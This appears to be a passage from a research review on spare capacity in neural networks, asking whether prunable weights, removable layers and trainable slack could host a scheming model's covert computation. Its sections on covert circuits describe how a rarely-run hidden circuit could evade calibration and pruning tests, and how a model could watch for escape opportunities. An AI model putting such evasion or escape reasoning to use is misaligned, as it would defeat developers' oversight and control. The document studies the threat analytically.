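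A likely cause is that the dictionaries for the unpruned and pruned models started from the same random values. A feature that is rarely active gets few updates during training and might stay close to where it started. It would then match its counterpart in the other dictionary however pruning had changed the model, and rare features would appear to survive best. Training the two dictionaries in each pair from different starting values would test this.

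Even if a feature really survived pruning, that would not show that the model can still use it. Borobia and colleagues switched off individual features and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effects of the features that had survived best and worst differed by at most 1.2%. The pruned model in the headline comparison was also badly damaged. Its perplexity had risen from 64 to 333, which is an increase in loss of about 1.6 nats. Such a model may well contain a direction for a rare fact and still get the fact wrong.

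*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) avoided the problem of mismatched dictionaries by using the same dictionary for the original and rounded models. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B, ran both models on the same text, and correlated each feature's activations across tokens. A feature counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the features did not survive. At 6 bits, only 51.3% survived, though the rest all had correlations of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded them rather than destroyed them.

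The features that degraded most were those that never became strongly active. After controlling for how strongly features were active, Duan found that rarer ones were no more fragile. This doesn't contradict the results on rare facts, because Duan counted only features active on more than one token in a thousand, which excluded 56% of the dictionary. The rarest features were not very rare either in the study by Borobia and colleagues, who evaluated the dictionaries on 300,000 tokens. A sample of that size would probably contain no example of a feature that is active once in a million tokens.

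The behavioural results deserve more weight than the feature studies in judging whether a model uses capacity on rare inputs. Wang and Bagci checked directly whether a model still knew a fact it had known before. The feature studies measured whether an internal pattern still looked the same, and their range of frequencies did not include the cases in the opening arithmetic.

### How a covert circuit could benefit from being rare

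A covert computation that took over capacity used for rare inputs would destroy something the model had learned. But if it displaced 200 of the features in the opening example, the average loss would rise by only 0.001 nats, a tenth of the tolerance there. On this evidence, much of what engineers take for spare capacity is in use, but losing it would barely raise the average loss.

Training may still respond to an increase in loss that is too small to detect in a compression test. Models learn many rare facts, so gradient descent must respond to reductions in loss far too small for an engineer to measure on a test set. The 0.000005 nats is an average over a million tokens, and on the one token where the feature matters, the loss is 5 nats. Over ten trillion tokens, training would have about ten million chances to restore a feature that a covert circuit had displaced.

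Running rarely could also protect a covert circuit. If it adds 5 nats of loss on one token in a million, it too raises the average loss by only 0.000005 nats. A circuit that seldom runs can also share weights with others while adding little to the loss, as the work on superposition showed. At that rate, there is a 77% chance that none of the engineer's 262,144 calibration tokens would activate it. The loss would be about the same whether pruning deleted the circuit or left it intact. However, the gradients that would build such a circuit are about as weak as those that would remove it.

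Restricting computation to rare inputs helps only with the parts of scheming that a model can postpone. A model could wait for an opportunity to escape before planning the details, but it would have to check for opportunities constantly, as Carlsmith described. In the simplest case, the check could rely on a feature that the model already computes for its ordinary work, such as whether a user has administrator access. If developers stage fake opportunities, the check becomes much harder, and the model has to do more of the work on ordinary inputs, where diverting capacity from prediction hurts performance far more.

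## Removable layers in language models

Unused weights within a layer leave room for parallel work but don't add serial steps. Carlsmith estimates what scheming requires in serial steps, so layers that engineers can delete without harming the model's performance look like the most relevant kind of spare capacity.

### What happens when engineers delete layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers called the residual stream for each token. Every layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back. If an engineer deletes a layer, the stream passes to the next layer without that update.

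Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They chose the block with the smallest angle between the stream entering it and the stream leaving it. To recover lost performance, they then trained a small set of added weights on up to 328 million tokens of web text. As they deleted more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, stayed nearly flat and then suddenly fell to the level of guessing. This happened when they had deleted about 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

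Half the layers were removable only if one measured the damage with certain exams. In Llama-2-70B, scores on two other tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), fell as soon as any layers were removed. The loss of the repaired models on web text also rose steadily with the number of deleted layers.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that deleting a single layer from a language model can have little effect or can sharply reduce its scores on GSM8K and on a programming test, depending on the layer. The layers that hardly mattered included some early ones in a Qwen model and some deep ones in a Llama model. The position of the sensitive layers varied between model families and tasks.

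In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that layer updates in the intact Llama 3.1 70B became much smaller relative to the residual stream about halfway through the network. They also skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the updates of later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little effect. When they skipped second-half layers only for the earlier tokens of a text, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed.

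Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current token. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the network mostly fine-tunes next-token probabilities, through operations that don't build on one another. So the late layers do contribute, but they may be a poor use of serial steps.

### The curse of depth

One explanation is that ordinary training leaves late layers with too little influence. Most language models normalise the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, an arrangement called pre-layer-norm. In symbols,

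x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + F(LN(x_ℓ))

where x_ℓ is the stream entering layer ℓ, LN is the normalisation and F is the layer's own computation. Because its input has a standard size, the layer starts training with updates of a roughly standard size too, however large the stream has become.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through a simple case in which every update has length 1 and points in a direction unrelated to the others. The squared lengths then add up, so after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. The second update turns the stream by 45 degrees. By the hundredth update, the stream has a length of about 10, so the update turns it by less than 6 degrees. The hundredth update would have to be about ten times as long to turn the stream by 45 degrees.

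Normalisation also makes late layers respond less to one another. If the stream has length 10, dividing it by its length makes any change from an earlier layer ten times smaller before the next layer receives it. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is the identity plus a term that shrinks as the stream grows, so a deep layer comes close to copying its input. Training could counteract this by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages that.

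Sun and colleagues named this problem the curse of depth in 2025. They proved that if the variance of the stream grows exponentially with depth, the influence of the first layer's input on the final output stays below a fixed bound, however many layers the network has. For example, suppose successive layers can magnify a small change by at most 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, with the excess over 1 halving each time. Even infinitely many such layers would magnify it at most about 2.4 times. The theorem assumes random, independent weights and inputs, and exponential growth is an extreme case. Muhtar, Song and colleagues describe the growth in practice as slower than exponential in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026).

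Muhtar and colleagues also trained models that differed only in their number of layers. In each trained model, they replaced one layer at a time with its best linear approximation, and called the layer effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%. The test is relevant to serial depth because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. The table converts their perplexities to losses.

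| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 2.619 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 2.614 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 2.605 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 2.600 |

Going from 12 layers to 32 added only six effective layers, for a total of 18. (The shares in the paper's text are somewhat lower, at 75% for the shallowest model and 53% for the deepest.) But the threshold for an effective layer is very high, at ten percent of a loss of 2.6, or 0.26 nats. That is 14 times the improvement from all 20 additional layers. A layer would count as ineffective even if replacing it raised the loss by 0.2 nats, which would be serious damage by the standards of the compression tests described earlier. The count of 18 in 32 therefore doesn't show that the other 14 layers are free.

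### Does rescaling bring the late layers back?

The best-known remedy for the curse of depth, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ to slow the growth of the residual stream. If the curse of depth explains why late layers are removable, LayerNorm Scaling should lower the loss and make those layers matter more.

The scaling seems to lower the loss in some experiments. In *Mix-LN* (2024), adding it reduced perplexity from 20.62 to 19.57 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 23.14 to 21.99 in one with 1 billion, and from 16.06 to 14.98 in one with 7 billion. These are reductions in loss of 0.05 to 0.07 nats.

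The evidence that the scaling makes late layers more useful is much weaker. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports no discernible improvement on three measures of depth use, and suggests that the scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers. The simple case above offers a possible reason. If the update of layer ℓ has length 1/√ℓ, the hundredth layer adds an update of length 0.1 to a stream of length about 2.3. This turns the stream by about 2.5 degrees, less than half as much as without the scaling. Training changes these lengths, so the calculation applies only at the start of training. Models that began shallow and gained layers during training made more use of their depth.

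The evidence from very deep models is also mixed. *LayerRoPE* (2026) tested models with up to 512 layers and found that those with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-layer-norm models kept improving up to 256.

The most careful comparison is *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained ten designs in several shapes and tuned the learning rate for each design. It held the number of parameters at about 400 million, so deeper models had to be narrower. The standard design got slightly worse with depth, and LayerNorm Scaling gave little or no consistent gain from depth. Two designs that change how layers pass on information did much better. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams and mix them, and full attention residuals let each layer take a weighted average of the outputs of all earlier layers.

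Wang and colleagues tested how much pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models depended on each other. They counted how often skipping one layer changed a later layer's update by more than 45%, and how often swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15%.

| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Pairs with a large effect from skipping | Pairs with a large effect from swapping |
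|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

Late layers can therefore build more on what earlier layers compute, and the standard residual stream seems to be part of what prevents this. At 1.6 billion parameters, depth still helped models with full attention residuals but no longer clearly helped those with hyper-connections, which may need finer tuning at that size.

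Deleting a single late layer from the hyper-connection model usually did only modest damage to its performance on a set of science questions, about as little as in the standard model. Layers can be easy to remove even when the network benefits from having them.

If training fails to use late layers well, a standard model has serial steps that a better-designed network would use for prediction. But a covert computation would also have trouble using these steps, because its late updates would be small relative to the residual stream and would hardly affect one another. Gradient descent apparently has difficulty building long chains of computation in late layers even when they would lower the loss, so there is little reason to expect it to build them for a computation that training doesn't reward. Designs that remove this obstacle also let the ordinary task use the full depth. According to Wang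 and colleagues, related designs are already in use in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.

### Depth for harder inputs

Late layers could also look dispensable because most test questions are too easy to need them. This idea fits the results of Gromov and colleagues, who suggested that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. The models they tested kept answering exam questions after losing some of their mathematical ability.

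However, a computation that runs identically on every input would produce the same pattern if its results mattered only for hard questions. To show that models keep depth in reserve, one has to show that they use more layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in the pretrained models they tested. The average position of the layers that influenced later tokens didn't change with the difficulty of a mathematics problem or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. Small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

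In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag with two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and AIME24, the latter taken from a contest for strong high-school students. One of their measures was the layer at which updates switch from mostly erasing the contents of the residual stream to mostly strengthening them. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, this happened at layer 43 for HellaSwag and layer 46 for both mathematics benchmarks. They concluded that effective depth is largely the same across tasks. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their layers, so their better answers probably came from writing down more steps.

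These measures are too crude to rule out a modest reserve. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability, which can be severe. One measure, based on intermediate predictions, put the effective depth of a 28-layer model at 20 for HellaSwag, 1 for GSM8K and 24 for AIME24. The ranking of tasks is also questionable. Hu and colleagues treated HellaSwag as easy, but it was one of the two tasks on which Gromov and colleagues saw immediate damage from removing layers. How difficult a task looks to people may be a poor predictor of how many layers it needs.

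In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used a task with a clearer scale of difficulty. A model reads a short family story, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and must supply the word "daughter" to complete a statement about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. Each additional relation makes the chain of family relations one step longer. The answer is a single token, so the model can't write down intermediate results.

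The researchers used the logit lens, which decodes the stream after each layer as if that layer were the last. In several of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the task.

A second test traced how information moved between tokens. The researchers changed one relation in a story, then replaced the model's internal state at one token and layer with the state from the original story. If this restored the original answer, the information about the relation was still at that token and layer. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at earlier layers. In the main experiment, it also began to reach the final token earlier, which would leave more layers for working out the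 answer. This earlier arrival disappeared in stories with a wider range of relations.

The evidence was clearer after Curth and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 and Pythia models (trained them further on a particular task) using stories with chains of up to ten relations. When they updated all the weights, answers to harder stories appeared later in the network, and the models exchanged information across much more of their depth. When they trained only small additions to the attention heads, the models still used more layers to move information in longer stories, but answers appeared at about the same depth regardless of length.

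The fully finetuned models lost their general ability to model language, and their accuracy fell on chains of 11 to 15 relations. The lightly finetuned models kept both. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully finetuned models had learned to use the whole network for the chains seen in training, leaving none of it for longer ones. They also suggest that ordinary language modelling limits which layers can do extra reasoning, for instance because the early layers have to assemble words from tokens.

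An answer that can already be decoded halfway through doesn't make the remaining layers idle. In almost all the pretrained models, the last layers shifted some probability away from family words, perhaps to avoid overconfidence. On the longest chains, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer on top in up to 50% of cases at an intermediate layer and only 10% at the end. (Part of the drop may be due to the format of the prompts.)

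If models do reserve some layers for hard inputs, a covert computation could use those layers on easy inputs with little effect on the trained task, but would compete with that task for them on hard inputs. This would be a disadvantage for a scheming model, because a real chance to escape seems more likely to come up during a long, complicated task than during a trivial one.

### Similarity without idle layers

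Some of the evidence for redundant layers is only that the residual stream is similar at different depths. The residual architecture produces much of this similarity by itself. Suppose again that every layer adds an equally large update unrelated to all the others, so no layer duplicates another. The stream after layer 32 is still the stream after layer 31 plus one update, so the two are similar.

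Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how strong this effect is. Their measure of similarity compares the patterns that two layers' streams form across many texts, and ranges from 0 to 1. In the idealised case, the similarity between layers ℓ and m, with ℓ the earlier one, is ℓ/m. Layers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.5, and layers 31 and 32 have a similarity of 0.97. They combine the similarities of all pairs into an "effective depth",

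D = L / (1 + (2/L) × the sum of the similarities over all pairs)

where L is the number of layers. For each layer m, the similarities with all earlier layers add up to (m − 1)/2, so the sum over all pairs is L(L − 1)/4. This gives D = 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. By this measure, even a thousand layers that each contribute something entirely new have an effective depth of less than two.

The same geometry affects the angle that Gromov and colleagues used to choose which layers to delete. In the idealised case, the angle is 45 degrees between layers 1 and 2 but only about 10 degrees between layers 31 and 32. A search for the smallest angle would choose late layers even if every layer contributed equally.

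Gahtan and colleagues then compared trained networks with copies that had random weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effective depth was 4.6% of the number of layers after training and 3.5% with random weights. For OLMo-2-13B, it was 2.9% in both cases. The largest difference in nine such pairs was 1.8 percentage points. By this measure, an untrained network can therefore look about as redundant as a trained one.

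Training still affects effective depth, which was below the idealised value in 15 of 16 trained models, usually by 20% to 44%. This was mainly because different layers' updates were correlated. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading the shortfall as a count of unused layers, and found their measure poor at predicting which layers can be deleted.

The architecture explains why residual streams look alike, but not why a model still passes an exam after losing 40 layers. A random network provides no baseline for the exam result because it has no accuracy to lose. Similarity alone provides no information about usable serial depth.

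### Layers that compute something only together

A more direct measure of serial work is how much one layer's computation depends on earlier layers' results. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, calculated a layer's update with and without the previous layer's update. The difference is the computation that requires both layers. For longer groups of layers, they subtracted everything attributable to smaller groups.

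In Pythia-6.9B, this joint part grew during training from 0.30 to 0.54 times the size of the last layer's update for pairs of layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 times for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because the joint part isn't a share of the update. It grew in all seven models studied. Deleting the joint part for groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B multiplied perplexity by 809, while a random change of the same size only doubled it. Deleting the joint part did more damage than the random change in every comparison, although the margin was much narrower in Amber-7B.

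That result counts against the idea that trained layers are mostly independent adjustments. It is consistent with the weak dependence Csordás and colleagues found in late layers, because Kim and Lim's figures are averages over the whole network. Kim and Lim mapped the development of the joint computation in detail for only one model, where it was concentrated in the early part of the network's interior.

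Similarity also failed to predict which layers could be removed with the least damage in Amber-7B, which had a perplexity of 11.0 when intact. Deleting the pair of neighbouring layers with the most similar streams raised perplexity to 55.7, while deleting the least similar pair raised it only to 26.9.

When late layers work independently of one another, a network can have spare serial steps without having spare weights. Ten layers that each make a separate adjustment could in principle be replaced by one layer ten times as wide, which would make all the adjustments in one step. But a trained network has a fixed width, and the weights of those ten layers are all in use. A covert ten-step computation would therefore have to take some neurons in each layer away from their existing work.

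A chain confined to late layers also couldn't grow much longer. Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when it passes between tokens. Later tokens can use a result from layer 60 of an 80-layer model only above layer 60, so reading more text doesn't add steps. The model could continue the chain by writing an intermediate result into its output and reading it back in at the first layer, but its developers could then inspect that text.

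## Slack that gradient descent can fill

The tests described so far all remove something from a network. A covert computation would add something, so the direct test of spare capacity is to train the network on a new task while preserving its old behaviour, and measure how much it learns before its loss on the old task starts to rise. That amount is the network's usable slack for the new task.

### How the retraining test works

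Ordinary retraining can't measure slack, because it doesn't reward keeping old skills, and gradient descent may destroy them even in a network with room for both old and new. In one experiment in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, learned facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed before it could recall almost any of the new ones, recovered as it learned the new facts, and later declined again. The model evidently held much of both sets for a while, so the early collapse didn't show that it was full.

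Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, dealt with this by penalising changes in the old behaviour. Their networks minimised

L_total = L_new + λ × D

where L_new is the loss on the new text, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D measures how far the network's predictions on old text have moved from the original ones. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Suppose the original network gave each of two tokens a probability of one half, and the retrained network gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Then D is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02 nats. With λ = 10, such a change is worth making only if it lowers the new loss by more than 0.2 nats.

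A frozen copy of the network can supply the old text, since language models can generate text that resembles their training data. In a small trial, a network with two million parameters learned four kinds of arithmetic and digit puzzles one after another. Plain training destroyed its accuracy on each earlier puzzle, but training with the penalty on self-generated examples preserved its accuracy on all of them.

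This method protects common behaviour better than rare behaviour. By default, each training step in these experiments included 16,384 tokens of old text, in 64 passages of 256 tokens. A feature that matters on one token in a million would come up about once in 61 steps, and the average loss would barely rise if it disappeared. A network that seems to learn something new without forgetting anything may therefore have lost skills that the test does not cover.

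### English first, then Spanish

For their main test, Marek and colleagues trained language models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish. They trained one model on 20 English tokens per parameter, or about 120 million in total, before switching to Spanish. That ratio is close to the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing power. They trained another on 17,000 English tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion, before the switch.

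The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, by an amount that depended on the strength of the penalty. Models of the same size trained on a mixture of the two languages from the start had a similar limit. None had a low loss on both languages once their loss stopped falling, so the order of training was not the main problem.

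In a follow-up, 6-million-parameter models with different amounts of English training had to reach a fixed loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, all of them reached it, but their English became much worse. A strong penalty preserved their English, but the models with the most English training failed to reach the target.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can fill unused capacity and that long training uses it up. But further training on English would have used some of the slack in the lightly trained model. The experiment leaves out this competition for capacity, because the penalty keeps the network close to its original predictions and doesn't reward better ones. In an ordinary training run, a covert computation would have to compete with everything the network still has to learn.

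Among models that had reached the same loss on English, larger ones forgot less while learning Spanish. A larger model normally needs less text to reach a given loss, so these models probably differed in tokens per parameter as well as in size. In a second set of models, which learned mathematics after general web text, larger models again forgot less, but the penalty reduced forgetting far more than extra size did. How much a model forgets in ordinary retraining is therefore a poor guide to how much spare capacity it has.

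The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affected forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models on English to a loss of 3.2 nats, then on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. The models forgot the least English when the learning rate was high for English and low for Spanish. They had the same architecture and the same English loss before the Spanish training, so they had the same spare capacity and differed only in how much of it gradient descent could use without damaging their English.

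### How full are larger models?

Estimates of storage capacity help explain why the two models behaved so differently. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a network with 6 million parameters can store 12 to 24 million bits. It would fill up after 120 million tokens if it retained an average of 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token, and after 100 billion tokens if it retained an average of 0.0001 to 0.0002.

The estimates depend on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the approach of Morris and colleagues with a different family of small transformers and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with their 3.6. A full network can still learn. Morris and colleagues found that when the amount of real text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. Such a model can make room by dropping details, which raises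 its loss on the passages they came from.

The amount of training text per parameter varies widely among public models. According to Marek and colleagues, it ranges from 7–20 tokens in models trained to make the best use of computing power to as many as 60,000 in small models designed to run on little computing power. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900 per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would have only 20, like the model that learned Spanish without losing performance elsewhere.

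For models built from many experts, the total number of parameters is probably the right measure for estimating storage capacity. *Physics of Language Models* reports that models with 32 experts per layer stored only about 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than ordinary models, even though they used less than a tenth of their parameters on each token.

Applying the ratio directly to frontier models would be risky. Most of the models that Marek and colleagues tested had at most 46 million parameters, and they judged capacity from size and loss, without measuring stored information. A large dataset contains more repetition than a small one, so 20 tokens per parameter may fill a trillion-parameter model less than a tiny one. But a larger model can also learn from rarer and subtler patterns, and later stages of training give it more to learn. The result makes it plausible that very large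 models have usable slack, but it doesn't show how much.

Spanish is also a demanding test, since a whole language contains far more information than most single skills. Marek and colleagues used around 200,000 examples to teach Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the penalty, the model improved at Verilog and kept nearly all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

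Larger models can learn narrow tasks even without old text to train on. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) retrained Llama 3 8B on Winogrande, a test in which the model fills a gap in a sentence. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 82%, but its average score on four general tests fell from 62% to 17%. They then undid many of the weight changes, prioritizing those that were large relative to the original weight. Accuracy on Winogrande stayed at 82%, and the general average returned to 62%. So most of the damage came from weight changes that the new task didn't need. However, both experiments measured forgetting by benchmark accuracy, which could easily miss a rise in loss of a few hundredths of a nat.

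### PackNet

An older method, *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017), directly tests whether pruned weights can learn another task. It starts with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 134 million weights, already trained on ImageNet, and proceeds as follows.

1. Set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, and retrain the others on ImageNet to recover the lost accuracy.
2. Freeze the surviving weights.
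3. Train the zeroed weights on a new task, such as telling bird species apart, with a new output layer. The frozen weights still take part, so the new task can use features learned for the old one.
4. Set the smallest 75% of the new task's weights back to zero, retrain the rest of them briefly and freeze those too.
5. Repeat with whatever weights are still free.

If the first step removes half the weights, 67 million are free. The second task uses about 17 million of them and the third about 13 million, which leaves 37 million for a fourth. The table compares the error rates when the first step removes 75% of the weights with those from training only a new output layer and from training a separate network for each task.

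| Task | New output layer only | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 9.8% | 8.7% |

The freed weights learned something useful, but making room for the other tasks raised the ImageNet error by about 2.5 points (0.9 points if the first step removed only half of the weights). The remaining capacity also shrank as tasks were added. With the smaller initial cut, the error on the cars task was 16.0% when it was the first task added and 19.9% when it was the third.

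But PackNet runs these tasks separately. For each task it stores a mask, a list of the weights to use, and sets all later weights to zero whenever an earlier task runs. Suppose a neuron in the ImageNet classifier receives a sum of 0.4 from its frozen weights, and a weight trained later for cars would add −0.7. Without the mask, the sum would fall to −0.3, the neuron would output zero instead of 0.4, and the error would spread through the following layers. The mask prevents this by switching the later weight off, but a covert computation would have to run in the same forward pass as the ordinary task, with its weights switched on.

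Mallya and Lazebnik also tried a version that can run two tasks at once. It removes whole filters, the equivalent of neurons in an image network, and blocks every connection from the new filters to the old ones, so the new filters can't change the output for the old task. They could remove only 4,000 of the 12,416 filters without substantially reducing accuracy on ImageNet, and 3,730 of those were in the last few layers, where they were of little use for learning new visual features. This left room for one additional task, which the network performed much worse than when they had freed individual weights. The error on cars was 34.8%, compared with 14.0% before, and the error on birds was 35.7%, hardly better than with a new output layer alone.

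On this evidence, VGG-16 had much less slack for simultaneous computation than you would expect from the number of prunable weights. Better methods of choosing filters might free more slack, and the old and new tasks didn't need to be completely separate, because circuits in superposition can share neurons. But the experimenters protected the old task by hand, which nobody would do for a covert computation.

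### Freed weights can go back to the old task

Training on the original task can also make use of weights that pruning has freed. Han, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *DSD*, tested this with dense-sparse-dense training. They trained a network as usual, removed its smallest weights and retrained the rest. Then they restored the removed weights, set to zero, and trained the whole network again on the same task. The table gives ImageNet error rates for networks that lost 30% of the weights in nearly every layer. The last column is for networks that were instead trained for longer in the usual way.

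| Network | Original | Pruned and retrained | Weights restored | Extra ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 31.1% | 30.6% | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| VGG-16 | 31.5% | 28.2% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.4% | 30.2% | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 23.6% |

By the usual standard, 30% of the weights were spare, since the networks performed better after pruning and retraining. Yet restoring those weights lowered the error by a further 0.6 to 1 point, so they were still useful for the original task.

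It is less certain how much of the gain came from pruning and restoring. The networks given additional ordinary training used a learning rate at least ten times lower than either later stage of dense-sparse-dense training, so they had less opportunity to change. The VGG-16 baseline was also weak. Mallya and Lazebnik started from a VGG-16 with 28.4% error, although the two groups may have tested their networks somewhat differently.

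*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) suggests how such competition works out in general. It analyses a simple network that learns a mixture of common and rare tasks, and proves that a network with room for N features does best to keep the N with the highest utility. A feature's utility is its frequency multiplied by how much it reduces the error when it applies. A feature that reduces the error by 0.02 on 10% of inputs has a utility of 0.002. One that reduces it by 0.5 on 0.25% of inputs has a utility of 0.00125, so a network with room for only one of them does best to keep the first.

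In their experiments, small networks learned a little of a rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Once a wider network had learned the common tasks, the gradients from those tasks became weak and stopped overwriting what it had learned of the rare ones, so that learning could accumulate. Language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters showed a similar pattern when the researchers mixed new tasks into their training text, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Large models therefore do have extra capacity, but gradient descent fills it first with rare parts of the training data.

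### Room that gradient descent cannot fill

Gradient descent can't directly train some unused parts of a network, because the slope of the loss is zero for their parameters. The simplest case is a dead neuron. For example, a neuron might add −0.6 to the weighted sum of two inputs, then output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.2 and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the result is never higher than −0.1, so the neuron always outputs zero. A small change to either weight or the constant leaves the output at zero, so the slope of the loss is zero for all three. The slope for each outgoing weight is also zero, because it is proportional to the neuron's output. Weight decay doesn't help, because shrinking the two weights and the constant by the same fraction keeps the result negative. An engineer could revive the neuron by changing the constant to zero,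 but gradient descent can revive it only by accident, if changes in earlier layers alter its inputs.

A neuron can also be active but have outgoing weights of zero. If its output is 0.5, and raising the next neuron's sum would lower the loss at a rate of 0.02 nats per unit, the slope for the outgoing weight is −0.01. Gradient descent will increase that weight and start to use the neuron. A pruning test counts both this neuron and an inactive one as spare, because an engineer could delete either without changing the network's output, but only the active one is slack that gradient descent can use.

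Most current language models use smoother activation functions, whose slope is rarely exactly zero. A neuron with a strongly negative input sum is dormant instead of dead, with a slope that may be a thousandth of the normal size. Common training methods also rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes, so even a tiny slope can move a weight if it keeps the same sign. Dormant neurons are therefore probably less of a barrier to gradient descent in these models than dead neurons in older designs.

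Whole networks can also become slower to learn, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each language per cycle. The models had 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

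Training on other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually became less efficient at learning it. This decline began right after the first cycle in the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, but only after the seventh in the model with 83 million. The number of tokens before the decline grew more slowly than model size, so if this trend holds, a larger model would start to decline after fewer tokens per parameter. Some decline also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed constant.

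A lack of room can't explain this decline. The copies didn't have to retain the other eight languages, and a network's capacity to represent Vietnamese alone doesn't depend on its current weights. Long training must have made good settings harder to reach. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that dormant neurons, growing weights and poorly functioning attention heads accompanied the decline, but they could not identify a cause. The changes in score were modest, at least in the early cycles. The largest model's score had improved by just over 1.5% before it began to fall.

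Models whose weights take only three values can fail more sharply. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) taught such models facts about invented people. Models with 25 million parameters learned about 0.35 bits per parameter, but this figure collapsed if the learning rate stayed in a certain range for too long. Three collapsed models recovered to only 0.13 to 0.16 bits per parameter after they were returned to a safe learning rate, while a new model reached 0.27 in the same amount of training.

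Better weight settings evidently existed, since the models had recently been using them, but gradient descent did not recover them in the time allowed. The models still retained most of their facts. The whole increase in loss came from birth months, which the models had never learned to predict and now predicted with too much confidence. The scoring formula subtracted these errors from the total.

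### How much data can training fit?

Counting the examples a network can learn perfectly is a broader way to measure how much capacity training can reach. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a small set of images or table rows. If it classified every one correctly, they started again from new random weights with a larger set, and continued until it failed. They also checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss, to avoid mistaking unfinished training for a lack of capacity.

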